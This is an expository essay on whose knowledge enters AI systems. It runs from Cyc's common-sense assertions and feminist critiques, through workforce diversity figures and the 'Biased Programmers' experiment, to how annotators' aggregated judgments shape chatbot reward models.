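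One item of knowledge was that a driver in America in the mid- or late twentieth century is unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. Adam objected that the risk also depends on the driver's sex, age and race and on the type of car. Lenat and Guha had restricted the assertion to one country and a few decades, though Adam and Furnival leave out both restrictions when they paraphrase it. Even with those restrictions, the assertion treats all American drivers alike.

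An assertion can do this and still be true of every driver. Suppose two people each drive slightly too fast on 300 days a year. The first has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a ticket on any one day. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance, because the police watch people like him more closely. A ticket is unlikely for either of them on a given day, but over a year the first driver has about a 3% chance of getting at least one, and the second about 26%. The second driver would therefore find the assertion a poor guide to his life, even though it is true.

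### Who is supposed to know all this?

Philosophers often discuss knowledge in the form "S knows that p", where S is a person and p is a fact. Adam and Furnival argue that AI researchers cared a great deal about p but hardly at all about S. The researchers assumed that S could be anyone, so they did not think it mattered who supplied the facts. In practice, the people who built the programs decided what counted as knowledge, and Adam describes their outlook as that of middle-class professional men.

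Cyc's builders were not all alike. Guha had come to the United States from India as a student, and Mary Shepherd co-wrote a 1986 article on Cyc. Adam was describing the dominant outlook, so these exceptions do not refute her, but even a somewhat mixed team can write down what it assumes is everyone's common sense. A waitress and a professor on the project could have agreed about speeding tickets, while the people most likely to object were those whom the police stopped more often.

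Adam and Furnival worried most about Cyc's possible use in law. What people take for granted differs between countries and can change quickly. Many people assumed, for instance, that children are better off with their mother when parents separate, but in 1994 the American lawyer Sharon Prost lost custody of her two children partly because the judge thought she worked too hard. A system that stored the older assumption as fact would have been out of date, and storing the judge's view might have been worse. Adam and Furnival also feared that Cyc's builders could enter prejudices about women, children or ethnic minorities as common sense. They give no example of this happening, so their evidence shows a danger in the design rather than actual harm.

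Cyc's builders called their store of knowledge "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe", which counts slightly in their favour. Keyes and Creel write that Cyc hid the fact that its knowledge came from a particular position, but the builders acknowledged this openly in the name. The name doesn't identify them, though, and someone using a program that ran on Cyc might never have seen it.

Cyc could also hold rival theories of one subject, such as economics, when its engineers judged them to be of similar standing. It kept Newton's physics too, because people still teach it. In the early 1990s the engineers went further and divided the knowledge base into contexts, which they called microtheories, so that an assertion could be true in one context and false in another. For example, Cyc could contain the assertion that vampires do not exist and, in a context for fiction, the assertion that Dracula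 is a vampire. Guha worked out the logic in his doctoral dissertation, and in 1998 Lenat listed culture, time and place among the ways in which contexts differ.

Adam's book came out that same year but quotes Lenat and Guha's 1990 account. She charged that Cyc had room for only one common sense. Contexts gave it room for more, but they didn't settle who decides what goes into Cyc. An engineer could have made a context for drivers the police often stop, but only after noticing that those drivers had a different experience. Adding contexts does not make researchers examine the assumptions they all share, which is what Harding asks them to do in her account of strong objectivity.

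### What the builders of expert systems left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who did long fieldwork among people who built expert systems, explained the systems' brittleness differently from Lenat. The builders told her that their systems tended to "fall off the knowledge cliff", which they considered a purely technical problem. Forsythe thought it also came from the builders' unnoticed assumptions about knowledge and work.

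The builders left a lot out even when they described their own jobs, a habit Forsythe called deleting the social. Drawing on Forsythe's writings, *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) recounts that the builders counted only building systems as real work, though they also spent many hours in meetings, writing grant applications and interviewing experts. They also did not count the secretaries and administrators, who were women, as members of "the lab".

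Builders who overlook such work in their own laboratory may well overlook it in a hospital. A doctor might tell the engineer that she reads the patient's notes and then decides on a dose, but not mention the clerk who finds the right notes or the nurse who warns her that this patient never finishes his tablets. The engineer's program would then give good advice only if someone else supplied what the clerk and the nurse knew. Such gaps were more likely because builders were usually advised to rely on a single expert. Adam and Furnival cite this advice, which was given because several experts would disagree.

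If Forsythe was right, Lenat's remedy could only partly work, because engineers with the same blind spots would be typing in the missing facts. But her fieldwork could not show how much of the brittleness came from these omissions. Measuring that would have required building two systems for the same hospital, one from interviews with a doctor and the other from watching the whole ward, and comparing their mistakes. Daniel Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay on MIT's course website, blames the tools instead, because engineers have to choose a formal way to write knowledge down for a computer, and that choice restricts what they can express. Both explanations can be true, since an engineer may overlook what a nurse knows and also have no good way to write it down.

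Widder found a similar ranking of work much later, in 75 interviews with AI developers and others between 2021 and 2023. Many interviewees saw ethics paperwork as a chore compared with the real work of building systems. One engineer, the only woman on her team, once worked out how to complete the forms needed to release a product, and after that her colleagues always left them to her.

### The systems Adam proposed

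Adam wanted to do more than criticise, and she described two systems that feminists might build. One gave advice on sex discrimination law in Britain, and Chloe Furnival had written a prototype of it for her master's degree in 1993. Adam and Furnival imagined it in public libraries, job centres and advice bureaux, where a woman who suspected her employer had treated her unfairly could use it without knowing any law.

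Legal expert systems at the time usually estimated whether a case would succeed. Furnival's prototype asked the user for the features of her case, found similar past cases, and suggested what she could do next, but left the decision to her. Adam and Furnival thought many women doubted their own evidence, and that a woman might gain confidence from seeing that a court had recognised something similar. They hoped the system would help users translate their experience into legal terms and see, for example, that what a manager called harmless flirtation might be sexual harassment.

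They acknowledged that they had not had the time or money to test the prototype with the public. They did not want to give false hope to women with weak cases, and they knew that an ordinary court would decide the matter however feminist the software was. They hesitated to claim that they had built an expert system on feminist principles, because nobody had done so before. The past cases the program searches are also biased, because they leave out women who blamed themselves and never complained, as Rhoda Unger once did.

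Adam's other example was a program that would handle conversation. When two people misunderstand each other, one of them usually notices and corrects the misunderstanding. Linguists call this conversational repair. Adam thought linguists had based their accounts of conversation mostly on how white men talk, and she proposed modelling repair on women's speech.

This runs the same risk as Gilligan's theory, since findings about a few women can easily be taken to describe all women. Adam recognised this and wrote that her model was one of white, middle-class, Anglo-American speech, which probably did not even fit the speech of Jewish New Yorkers. She therefore said which people her model described, as she had criticised Cyc's builders for not doing. But if a program fits only some speakers, more programs are needed for everyone else, and somebody has to collect those people's speech and pay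 for the work.

### Does machine learning bring the problem back?

Hardly anyone now builds AI by typing in facts, but Keyes and Creel argue that machine learning has revived the question of whose knowledge a system contains. Engineers train systems on whatever large collections they can get cheaply, such as photographs from Flickr, articles from Wikipedia and pages copied from the web. The people who post photographs and write encyclopaedia articles are not a random sample of humanity. Keyes and Creel cite the media scholar Safiya Noble, who searched for images of "business attire" and got only white men in suits.

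The comparison with Cyc has limits. A small staff wrote Cyc, while millions of people wrote the web, including drivers who complain about the police. A language model trained on this text can produce many opinions about speeding tickets and will often mention that the risk depends on the driver, but it may still give the majority's answer most of the time. It is also harder to correct, because Cyc's engineers could look up an assertion and change it, whereas nobody can simply open a neural network and find the sentence about speeding tickets.

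Keyes and Creel think that trying to fix a dataset by collecting more data from the people missing from it can do harm. When critics showed that face recognition worked badly on some groups, companies took this as a reason to gather more images of those people's faces. The systems could then track them as accurately as everyone else. A group may have good reasons to stay out of a database, so Keyes and Creel looked for a way for a system to learn from many kinds of people without one company holding everybody's data.

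They suggest a form of federated learning. If a company used it to make its phones predict the next word of a message, the messages would stay on the phones. Each phone would adjust its own copy of the model and send only the adjustments to a central computer, which would usually average them. Normally, the company would copy the messages to its own computers and train one model on them.

This gives some privacy protection, but averaging favours the majority. Suppose 20 of 1,000 phones belong to speakers of a dialect, and a certain word comes next 90% of the time in their messages but 10% of the time in everyone else's. If every phone counts equally, the shared estimate is 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10%, or 11.6%. The dialect speakers have contributed to a model that still predicts their messages badly. The company has also decided that everyone's phone should learn to predict the next word.

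Keyes and Creel therefore prefer multitask federated learning, in which the participants can set different goals. The phones might share the part of the model that covers ordinary spelling and grammar, while the 20 dialect speakers train another part for themselves. The speakers could also join with others on a task the company had never thought of. Adam's program for women's conversation could learn this way, without anyone first collecting a huge archive of women's speech.

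Some other methods that Keyes and Creel discuss would be easier to introduce. The researcher Rodrigo Ochigame proposed rearranging search results so that several parts of the world appear near the top. In one search for scientific papers on climate change, nine of the first ten results came from North America and Western Europe and one from Latin America. Keyes and Creel show how a search engine could instead take the two highest-ranked papers from each of five regions. Another option is to train several models and pick one at random for each decision, instead of combining their answers. This preserves minority answers, though it probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

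This kind of variety does not suit every task. Keyes and Creel acknowledge that doctors would be right to abandon a diagnostic system that deliberately did not suggest the most likely illness. Variety makes most sense where people can reasonably want different answers, as when they search for suitable clothes for an interview.

Keyes and Creel describe their federated system but did not build it, so nobody knows how well it would serve the dialect speakers. Twenty people may also produce too few messages to train even a small part of a model. Keyes and Creel admit that the method does not change how people produce data or whose knowledge others respect. Phone owners could set their own goals only if the engineers who design the system let them.

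## Who designs AI now and whether it changes the systems

The engineers who design today's AI systems are a more mixed group than the men who met at Dartmouth, but most are still men. Researchers know much less about whether a different group would build different systems.

### What the workforce figures count

In August 2026 LinkedIn reported that women made up 26% of the people hired into AI jobs in the United States in 2025, compared with 50% of those hired into other jobs. The figures come from its members' profiles, so they leave out people who don't have one. LinkedIn got a similar result in a separate study of about 15,000 companies in 27 countries, which counted everyone in the field rather than only new hires. According to Carrier Management (2026), women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% of AI roles elsewhere.

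These categories are broad. In the study of companies, LinkedIn counted members as "AI talent" if they had ever held an AI job or listed at least two AI engineering skills, so people who had left the field could still count. A company counted as an AI firm if such people made up at least a tenth of its workforce.

Women's share also varies a lot between jobs. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports that 82% of newly hired "members of technical staff", a title AI laboratories often give to the people who develop their models, were men. The median advertised pay for these jobs is $223,000. Data annotators, who label examples for AI systems to learn from, are about half women, and their median pay is $51,000. If companies hired many more annotators, women's share of AI jobs could rise without any change in who designs the models.

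LinkedIn found that women hold 13% of executive AI leadership posts at AI companies. Carrier Management instead describes the 13% as the share of all executive positions held by women with AI backgrounds, and compares it with about 19% outside AI. The two descriptions can give very different numbers. If ten of a company's 20 executives have AI backgrounds and two of those ten are women, women hold 20% of its AI leadership posts, but women with AI backgrounds hold only 10% of its executive positions. LinkedIn's description is probably the right one because LinkedIn did the counting.

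Over 40% of private AI companies in California had no female directors, Hinchliffe (2025) reported in Fortune. This may reflect much the same imbalance as the hiring figures rather than a worse one, because such companies' boards can be very small. If 26% of possible directors were women and each company picked three at random, about 41% of boards would have no women.

*Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, mostly measures how Americans use AI and whom they see talking about it. In a survey of more than 5,000 adults, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but desktop browsing records showed no significant difference. In a sample of news articles, AI headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women, though a few famous executives could account for much of that. Both men and women thought AI development represented men's needs better,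 but this belief doesn't show whether the products actually suit men better.

### Where the researchers come from

The national origins of AI researchers have changed much more than their sex ratio. MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank, classified leading researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main AI conferences, by the country where they earned their first degree. China accounted for 47%, up from 29% in 2019. The United States accounted for 18% and India for 5%. Even at American institutions, researchers with first degrees from China slightly outnumbered those with American ones.

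MacroPolo's count is four years old, and it leaves out people who build systems without publishing. It probably understates India's influence, since Indian-born engineers have led Google and Microsoft for years.

People from Africa and Latin America are still scarce. Stinson and Vlaad cite a 2019 report that put the share of researchers at major AI firms who were Black at only 2 to 4%, and the share who were Latinx at 3 to 6%. These figures measure ethnicity, so they are only indirect evidence of where the researchers grew up.

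The term "non-Western" therefore no longer describes one situation. A graduate in Beijing can now work on a leading model without going abroad, which Jiang Xinsong could not have done in 1972. An Indian engineer in Seattle may be well paid but need her employer's support for a visa, and a graduate in Kinshasa may have no AI laboratory within reach. A company with many Chinese and Indian engineers may still know very little about Kinshasa, and an engineer who tests a chatbot in English and Mandarin will not notice that it answers badly in Lingala.

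### How designers could affect a system

Designers could influence a system in at least four ways:

- They choose the problem. Apple launched its Health app in 2014 without a way to track periods and added one the following year.
- They try the system out on themselves, so they tend to find the faults that affect people like them.
- They decide which complaints deserve a response.
- They make mistakes, and colleagues with similar habits may make the same ones without anyone noticing.

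Outsiders can sometimes change which problems researchers work on. Stinson and Vlaad describe how AIDS activists in the late 1980s learned enough medicine to argue with researchers about drug trials. The researchers had wanted controlled experiments, while the activists, whose friends were dying, wanted to know which treatments would help real patients. Together they developed a more practical kind of trial. The activists did this without becoming medical researchers, but they had to organise and study first.

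### The soap dispenser and three kinds of diversity

The soap dispenser that failed to detect a Black man's hand shows what can go wrong when designers test on themselves. A dispenser like this shines light downward and releases soap when enough light bounces back. Suppose the engineer sets the threshold at 40%, and a pale hand reflects 60% of the light, a white paper towel 80% and a dark hand 25%. The pale hand and the towel trigger the dispenser, but the dark hand does not. If the engineer has pale hands and tests only on them, every test succeeds. Lowering the threshold to 20% would fix the fault, provided the basin below reflects less than that.

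Some people who saw the video called it a hoax or blamed the angle of the man's hand. Engineers replied that this was a known problem with such devices. If they were right, the manufacturer could have learned about the fault by asking other engineers, even without employing anyone with dark skin.

Stinson and Vlaad use the case to ask what people mean when they call for more diversity. They borrow three definitions from the philosopher Daniel Steel and colleagues:

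- Egalitarian diversity is greatest when a team has equal numbers from every group.
- Representational diversity is greatest when a team matches some reference population, such as a country's residents or its computer science graduates.
- Normic diversity is greatest when everyone differs from what the field treats as normal, for example white men. A team made up entirely of Asian women would have a lot of normic diversity but little egalitarian diversity.

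Whether 26% is a low share of women depends on what it is compared with. It is 24 percentage points below an equal share and 11 points below 37%, which Stinson and Vlaad give as the highest share of American computer science degrees women have ever earned. But women now earn somewhat less than a quarter of those degrees, so an employer who hired recent graduates without regard to sex would end up with roughly 26% women.

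Hiring in proportion to the population would not reliably have caught the dispenser's fault either. About 13% of Americans are Black, so at a company that matched that share, a team of five would have no Black member about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.498). If 5% of the company's engineers were Black, about 77% of such teams would have none.

For this reason Stinson and Vlaad prefer egalitarian or normic diversity, at least for a while, so that each new colleague is likely to add experience the team lacks. But the number of groups multiplies quickly. With two sexes, five ethnic groups and a distinction between disabled and non-disabled people, a team needs 20 members to include one of each combination. For a soap dispenser, testing every model on a set of sample hands in different shades would be much easier. A dark-skinned colleague would have helped mainly by making the team realise it needed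 the samples.

Some faults are harder to test for. At American airports, a security officer presses a pink or a blue button based on how each passenger looks, and a scanner compares the passenger's body with a standard female or male shape. Many trans people set off an alarm whichever button the officer presses. Trans travellers discovered the pattern by comparing experiences, but they also needed to learn about the buttons, which airport staff knew about and most passengers did not. An engineer would have needed to know both things to prevent the problem. An adjustment like the dispenser's would not have solved it, because bodies do not come in two standard shapes.

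Testing on oneself can also work well. One developer Widder interviewed was making a health app that scans people's bodies, and members of his team volunteered to be scanned. They knew that seeing the measurements was a personal experience, and they wrote a tutorial warning users that they might be shocked.

### Which complaints companies act on

Hiring someone who notices a fault does not help much if her colleagues ignore her. Widder spoke to a virtual reality worker who was the only woman of colour on her team. When she put on the headset, she saw white hands in place of her own. She asked for a choice of skin colours and a way to use the system with one hand, and pointed out that a well-known program already offered both.

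She first cited research suggesting that inclusive products bring customers back. When that failed, she described her own experience, though she worried that her colleagues would treat it as a quirk of hers. She had asked for the change herself, but she was not a paying customer. Her colleagues told her that "nobody asked for it", and they made everyone's hands grey.

The team may have refused for ordinary reasons, such as cost, and teams turn down men's requests too. Widder interviewed 57 men, 13 women and a few others, and did not ask them all the same questions, so the interviews show how such a refusal can happen but not whether it happens more often to women. Still, in this case, having a woman of colour on the team was not enough to change the product the way she wanted.

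Complaints backed by numbers seem to be more effective. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how often commercial systems misjudged the sex of people in photographs, and found the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. Newspapers and witnesses before the US Congress cited their results. Widder worries that if companies respond only to measurements, they will dismiss what people know from experience. This worry is reasonable, but a company with a million users cannot act on every personal request, and counting is one way to find out which problems are common. It might be better for companies to treat one person's complaint as a reason to check how many others have the same problem.

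Students may learn early to keep certain concerns to themselves. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe their own training as AI researchers. An assignment in an introductory course required them to delete patients whose data looked unusual, then predict insurance risk from the remaining medical records. They realised that the patients they had to delete included people like themselves. The assignment included a discussion question about how this might affect such patients, but the automatic grader still required the reduced data. They assumed that their unease came from inexperience and carried on.

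It makes sense to delete some unusual records, such as one with a patient's weight mistyped as 700 kilograms, but the assignment apparently did not teach students to distinguish a typing error from a rare illness. Raman and colleagues chose the episodes after 16 hours of recorded discussion among themselves, and their teachers might describe the course differently. Still, the group did what standpoint theorists recommend, comparing their experiences until they could say what had bothered them.

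### An experiment with 400 engineers

Stories like these cannot show whether women or minority engineers generally write fairer programs. Cowgill and colleagues tested this by giving about 400 engineers the same job and comparing what they built. They registered their plan in advance (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua 2019, *Biased Programmers?*), which makes it harder to report only the favorable results.

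Around 80% of the engineers studied in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) were taking a machine learning course at a large research university and did the task as graded homework. The rest were experienced freelancers. Men made up 71% of the whole group, which was 52% East Asian, 28% white, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino.

Each engineer had to write a program that predicted people's scores on a mathematics test from facts in a job application. The data came from an international survey of adults' skills, so the researchers knew everyone's real score. Each program then made predictions for the same 20,000 new people, which produced 8.2 million predictions in all. The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

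1. The first group got biased training data, in which the sample of people was unrepresentative in a realistic way.
2. The second got representative data.
3. The third got the biased data and a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The fourth got the biased data, the reminder and a short guide, in plain language, to correcting for an unrepresentative sample.

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had planned to skew the data against women by choosing people who fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics. Suppose half of all women score 240 and half score 280, so their average is 260, the same as men's. If 80% of the women in the training data come from the lower half, the average for women in that data is 248. A program that learns from this data will tend to predict women's scores about 12 points too low, even if its programmer has no prejudice.

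Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy. To check for discrimination, they gave the programs pairs of applicants identical except for their sex and compared the predictions. They also gave the engineers an implicit association test, which is meant to measure unconscious bias by how quickly people link words about gender and careers.

Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Unexpectedly, engineers who had representative data worked longer and responded more to the rewards, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the data's benefit. The simple reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by reducing the scatter in their predictions rather than by removing bias. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

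Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people who showed little unconscious bias on the test wrote less biased programs. The technology news site VentureBeat first reported that white men were the worst at reducing bias, then corrected its headline and article.

This negative result is stronger for women than for some minorities. About 120 of the engineers were women, or roughly 30 in each of the four groups, so the experiment could have missed a small difference between the sexes. Only about 20 were Black or Latino, or around five in each group, which is too few to conclude much about Black engineers.

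The experiment did find that two men's programs were more likely to be wrong about the same people in the same direction, while a woman's program supplied information that was "equally predictive but uncorrelated". A mixed pair so gained more from combining its predictions, as the formula for averaging estimates implies.

Cowgill's publication list (2026) still includes only a 2020 conference version, titled *Biased Programmers and Data*, so the full study does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

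### What the experiment says about diverse teams

The results support the argument that variety helps because people's errors cancel out. They count against the idea that a company can make its programs fairer just by having women write them. Standpoint theorists can accept this, since they say that nobody gets a standpoint automatically, and Stinson and Vlaad read the experiment that way. But the experiment did not test whether an achieved standpoint helps. To test that, the researchers would have had to compare engineers who had discussed discrimination as a group against engineers who had not.

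Stinson and Vlaad also say that different groups showed different biases, and that a mixed team helps because its members do not all share the same ones. This goes further than the evidence, because the errors that cancelled out were mistakes in predicting scores, which need not be biases against anyone. Averaging also does not remove a bias that the whole team has picked up from skewed data.

It is also unclear why men's errors were more alike. Perhaps more of them used the same popular method. If so, a manager could get some of the same benefit by asking two men to use different methods. The overlap in engineers' errors would be a better guide to pairing them than their sex.

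The experiment's design also ruled out most of the ways designers could affect a system. The researchers chose the problem and supplied the data, and the engineers had no users who might complain. Nor could the engineers test the program on themselves, as they could a soap dispenser. The only effect left to measure was that of shared errors. In a company, somebody decides which data to collect and whether it is good enough, so "biased data" can result from designers' choices. Cowgill and colleagues are right that bad data did more harm than the engineers who worked with it, but they did not study the people who would normally choose the data.

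### How far this applies to large language models

Each engineer in the experiment wrote a whole program alone, and every prediction had a correct answer. But at an AI company, hundreds of people work on one large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Many of its answers, such as advice about a quarrel with a sister, cannot be checked against a test score.

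The benefit of averaging is therefore the hardest result to apply to AI. When two engineers work on the same language model, they usually argue until they agree on one design or their manager decides. Their errors can cancel only if both of them influence the decision. Two companies' models could in principle be used to check each other, but if both were trained on much the same web pages, they may share many errors regardless of who designed them.

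The finding about data probably applies better to language models, because they learn even more of their behaviour from data. Companies also train these models on annotators' judgments of which answers are good, so annotators may affect a model's behaviour more directly than many of its engineers do.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on language models. Building 400 large ones would cost far too much, but researchers could start from one small existing model. They could assign teams at random to be uniform or mixed, let each team choose its own training examples and tests, and then have people from many countries use the resulting models without knowing who made them. Unlike the engineers who predicted test scores, these teams could choose which problems to work on and try the models on themselves.

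## Whose judgments go into the labels that train AI

Annotators help shape how a chatbot answers. A company has a language model write several answers to the same question and pays annotators to pick the one they prefer. After many thousands of these choices, the company adjusts the chatbot to write more answers like the ones they picked.

### From a person's choice to a chatbot's answer

Companies differ in the details, but the work usually goes through these steps, and a minority's judgment can disappear at any of them:

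1. The company recruits annotators, often through an online platform. It hears nothing from people who cannot use the platform or read the language of the task.
2. It writes instructions. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, note that a small group of researchers and developers usually does this and that annotators have little say. An annotator who sees a problem that the instructions do not mention may have nowhere to record it.
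3. A language model writes the answers. If they all reflect one outlook, nobody can choose another.
4. The annotators make their choices, and the company discards careless work. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) lists the warning signs its researchers used: people who worked unusually fast or slowly, gave the same response again and again, or disagreed with everyone else unusually often. The researchers then checked each suspect by hand. A company that skipped the check could throw out a careful person for being in the minority.
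5. The company combines the judgments, for example by majority vote. This is called aggregation.
6. It trains a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer.
7. It tunes the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In many datasets only one person judges each set of answers, so there is no majority vote. The reward model combines the judgments instead, because it has to fit everyone's choices with one set of scores. Since no votes are counted, nobody notices whose judgments were overridden.

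### The same votes, counted two ways

Suppose 100 annotators read a joke about people with a certain accent and say whether it is harmful. Eighty come from a group in which 30% call it harmful, and 20 come from a group in which 90% do. In total, 42 annotators call the joke harmful (24 from the larger group and 18 from the smaller one), so the majority label is "harmless".

The company could instead give the two groups equal weight. The average of 30% and 90% is 60%, so the label becomes "harmful". Each person in the smaller group then counts four times as much as each person in the larger one. If everyone counted equally, the smaller group would have to make up more than a third of the annotators to reverse the label.

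The same thing happens inside a reward model. A common kind uses a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each answer gets a score, and if answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

The gap a − b is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that people prefer A. Suppose A and B are identical except that B contains the joke, and everyone who finds the joke harmful prefers A. If 42% prefer A, the gap is ln(0.42/0.58), or about −0.32, and the answer with the joke scores higher. If the two groups are weighted equally, the gap is ln(0.60/0.40), or about +0.41, and the answer without the joke scores higher. Separate reward models would give a gap of −0.85 for the larger group and +2.20 for the smaller one, so −0.32 matches neither group's gap.

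Tuning then exaggerates the result. Companies usually reward the chatbot for high scores but penalise it for moving too far from the way it wrote before. In theory, the best trade-off multiplies the chatbot's original odds of choosing A over B by e^((a − b)/β), where a and b are the scores of A and B, and β is the strength of the penalty. If the chatbot used to include the joke half the time and β is 0.1, a 58% majority for the joke makes the chatbot include it about 96% of the time. With equal weights, the 60% majority against the joke would make the chatbot leave it out about 98% of the time. Users never see the decision about weights that determines which of these happens.

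The label would also depend partly on which annotators happened to be chosen. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports that most annotation tasks use only three to five people per conversation. If the company picked five of the 100 annotators at random, the panel would include nobody from the smaller group about 32% of the time. About 35% of such panels would call the joke harmful by majority vote.

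Equal weighting is not neutral either, because the company has to decide which groups to count. The same 100 people would give a different result if the company divided them by age or religion.

### Who the annotators are

Researchers in richer countries define most of the tasks, and companies usually outsource the annotation to poorer countries, so American annotators are only part of the workforce. Gao and colleagues say that workers in these poorer countries are often underpaid and lack legal protection.

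Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, report that just 115 people made the 169,352 comparisons in a well-known dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. That averages nearly 1,500 each, so a few people with unusual tastes could have had a noticeable effect.

Several newer datasets record who the annotators were. Google researchers and their collaborators built one of them, DICES, by recruiting people in the United States and India to judge conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They collected about 70 judgments for each of 990 conversations and about 120 for each of another 350.

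*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 language models and scored the answers on a slider. Participants earned £9 an hour and had to speak English. Despite the number of birth countries, they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, built a dataset called Community Alignment from 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, far more than PRISM's participants did. People who label data for a living in Nairobi or Manila appear in neither dataset's description, and the results may not apply to them.

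### Answers that annotators never get to choose

Recruiting a wider range of annotators does little good if they all choose from the same narrow set of answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, a devout annotator can only pick the one she dislikes least, and her choice will be recorded as her preference.

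To find out how common this is, they surveyed nationally representative samples from the five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. The researchers prepared three of the answers to differ in values. On some requests, one answer was more traditional and religious, one more secular, and one balanced. On others, the answers contrasted self-expression with economic or physical security. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama, a Meta language model.

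People's choices varied widely in every country. The researchers gave the same requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had preferences in the same region as the models' answers. When a model wrote four answers to one request, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time, on average.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four answers together and told it to make them represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They then trained models on the old and new kinds of answer sets, rewarding one outlook at a time. Models trained on the new sets expressed the chosen outlook more strongly than before about 70 to 90% of the time, while those trained on the old sets did so little more often than chance.

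The language model GPT-4o replaced the annotators in that last test and also graded the results. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn an outlook once the answers include it, but it does not show that real people would be happier with the chatbot.

### How much an annotator's background matters

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* uses 101,286 DICES ratings by 252 people to test whether people's backgrounds affect what they call unsafe. Sex alone made no clear difference, nor did race alone for most groups, but some combinations of the two did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to rate a conversation as unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters of either sex to do so.

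Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to serious content. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. For white raters it rose by 11 percentage points. But there were only ten Indigenous raters, from very different peoples, and 24 raters in the category that included East Asian women, so two or three unusual individuals could have produced much of either result.

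A company would have missed the contrast between South Asian and East Asian women if it had analysed race and sex separately, or if it had put both groups in a single "Asian" category.

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a small sample of people pick their favourite model, then checked how highly everyone else had rated it. In the United States, samples of 100 white people picked models that suited the whole population slightly better than the picks of 100 representative people did, but suited non-white Americans worse. A company that looked only at the overall average would have considered the all-white sample an improvement.

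The models' rankings also varied with where participants lived. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this was probably chance, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rankings no longer matter, but companies still compare models by asking samples of people which they prefer.

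When Americans compared the most popular model with up to three others, they rated it highest only 45% of the time.

### Why background predicts individuals badly

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, found that knowing an annotator's age, sex, race and education hardly helps to predict her labels, although it should if background matters. They combined five datasets (including part of DICES) in which 2,614 people had judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. They trained a language model to predict each person's label from the text alone, and then trained it again with those four facts added, an arbitrary number identifying the person, or both.

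When the model had already learned from a person's other labels, the four facts improved its predictions somewhat. The identifying number improved them much more, and adding the four facts to it made almost no further difference. For people who were new to the model, the four facts gave practically no improvement over the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that the apparent benefit of giving the model demographic facts about annotators came mainly from people with rare combinations of traits. If only one annotator is an Asian man in his early sixties with a postgraduate degree, that description identifies him as well as an ID number would. The model then learns his individual labeling habits rather than a pattern shared by older Asian men.

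This can be true even when groups really differ. In the joke example, someone who guessed "harmless" for every annotator would be right about 58 of the 100. Someone who knew each person's group could guess "harmful" for the smaller one and be right about 74. But if 40% of the larger group and 48% of the smaller group had called the joke harmful, the best guess for every annotator would be "harmless", whichever group they belonged to. The eight-point gap would still be real, and it could change the majority judgment on a text that divided people almost evenly.

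Most of the differences in Orlikowski and colleagues' data are probably of this smaller kind. Their datasets consist largely of ordinary emails, tweets and comments, and they acknowledge that background seems to matter most when a text concerns the annotator's own group, as when gay people judge homophobic remarks. The model also has only four broad facts about each person, so it could not distinguish a devout woman from an atheist woman of the same age, race and education.

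Some developers save money by telling a language model to answer as, say, a 40-year-old Black woman with a college degree, instead of asking people who fit that description. The labels then look diverse without including those people's judgments. These results are a good reason to avoid the practice.

### When ignoring disagreement is a mistake

No company can preserve every disagreement, and some disagreements are just errors. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) try to say which ones matter. They call it "perspectival homogenization" when some part of an AI system's development removes or weakens relevant disagreement without good reason. A majority vote can do this, and so can the choice of whom to recruit or a report that gives only the final labels.

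On their account, ignoring disagreement is a fault mainly when a task is complex or uncertain, or depends on knowledge that only some people have. They imagine an evaluator who judges a chatbot's answer unsafe because she knows of a database that could be combined with it to expose someone's identity. Her colleagues don't know about the database and call the answer safe. If the company takes a majority vote, it discards the only judgment based on the relevant fact, and her colleagues never learn about the problem.

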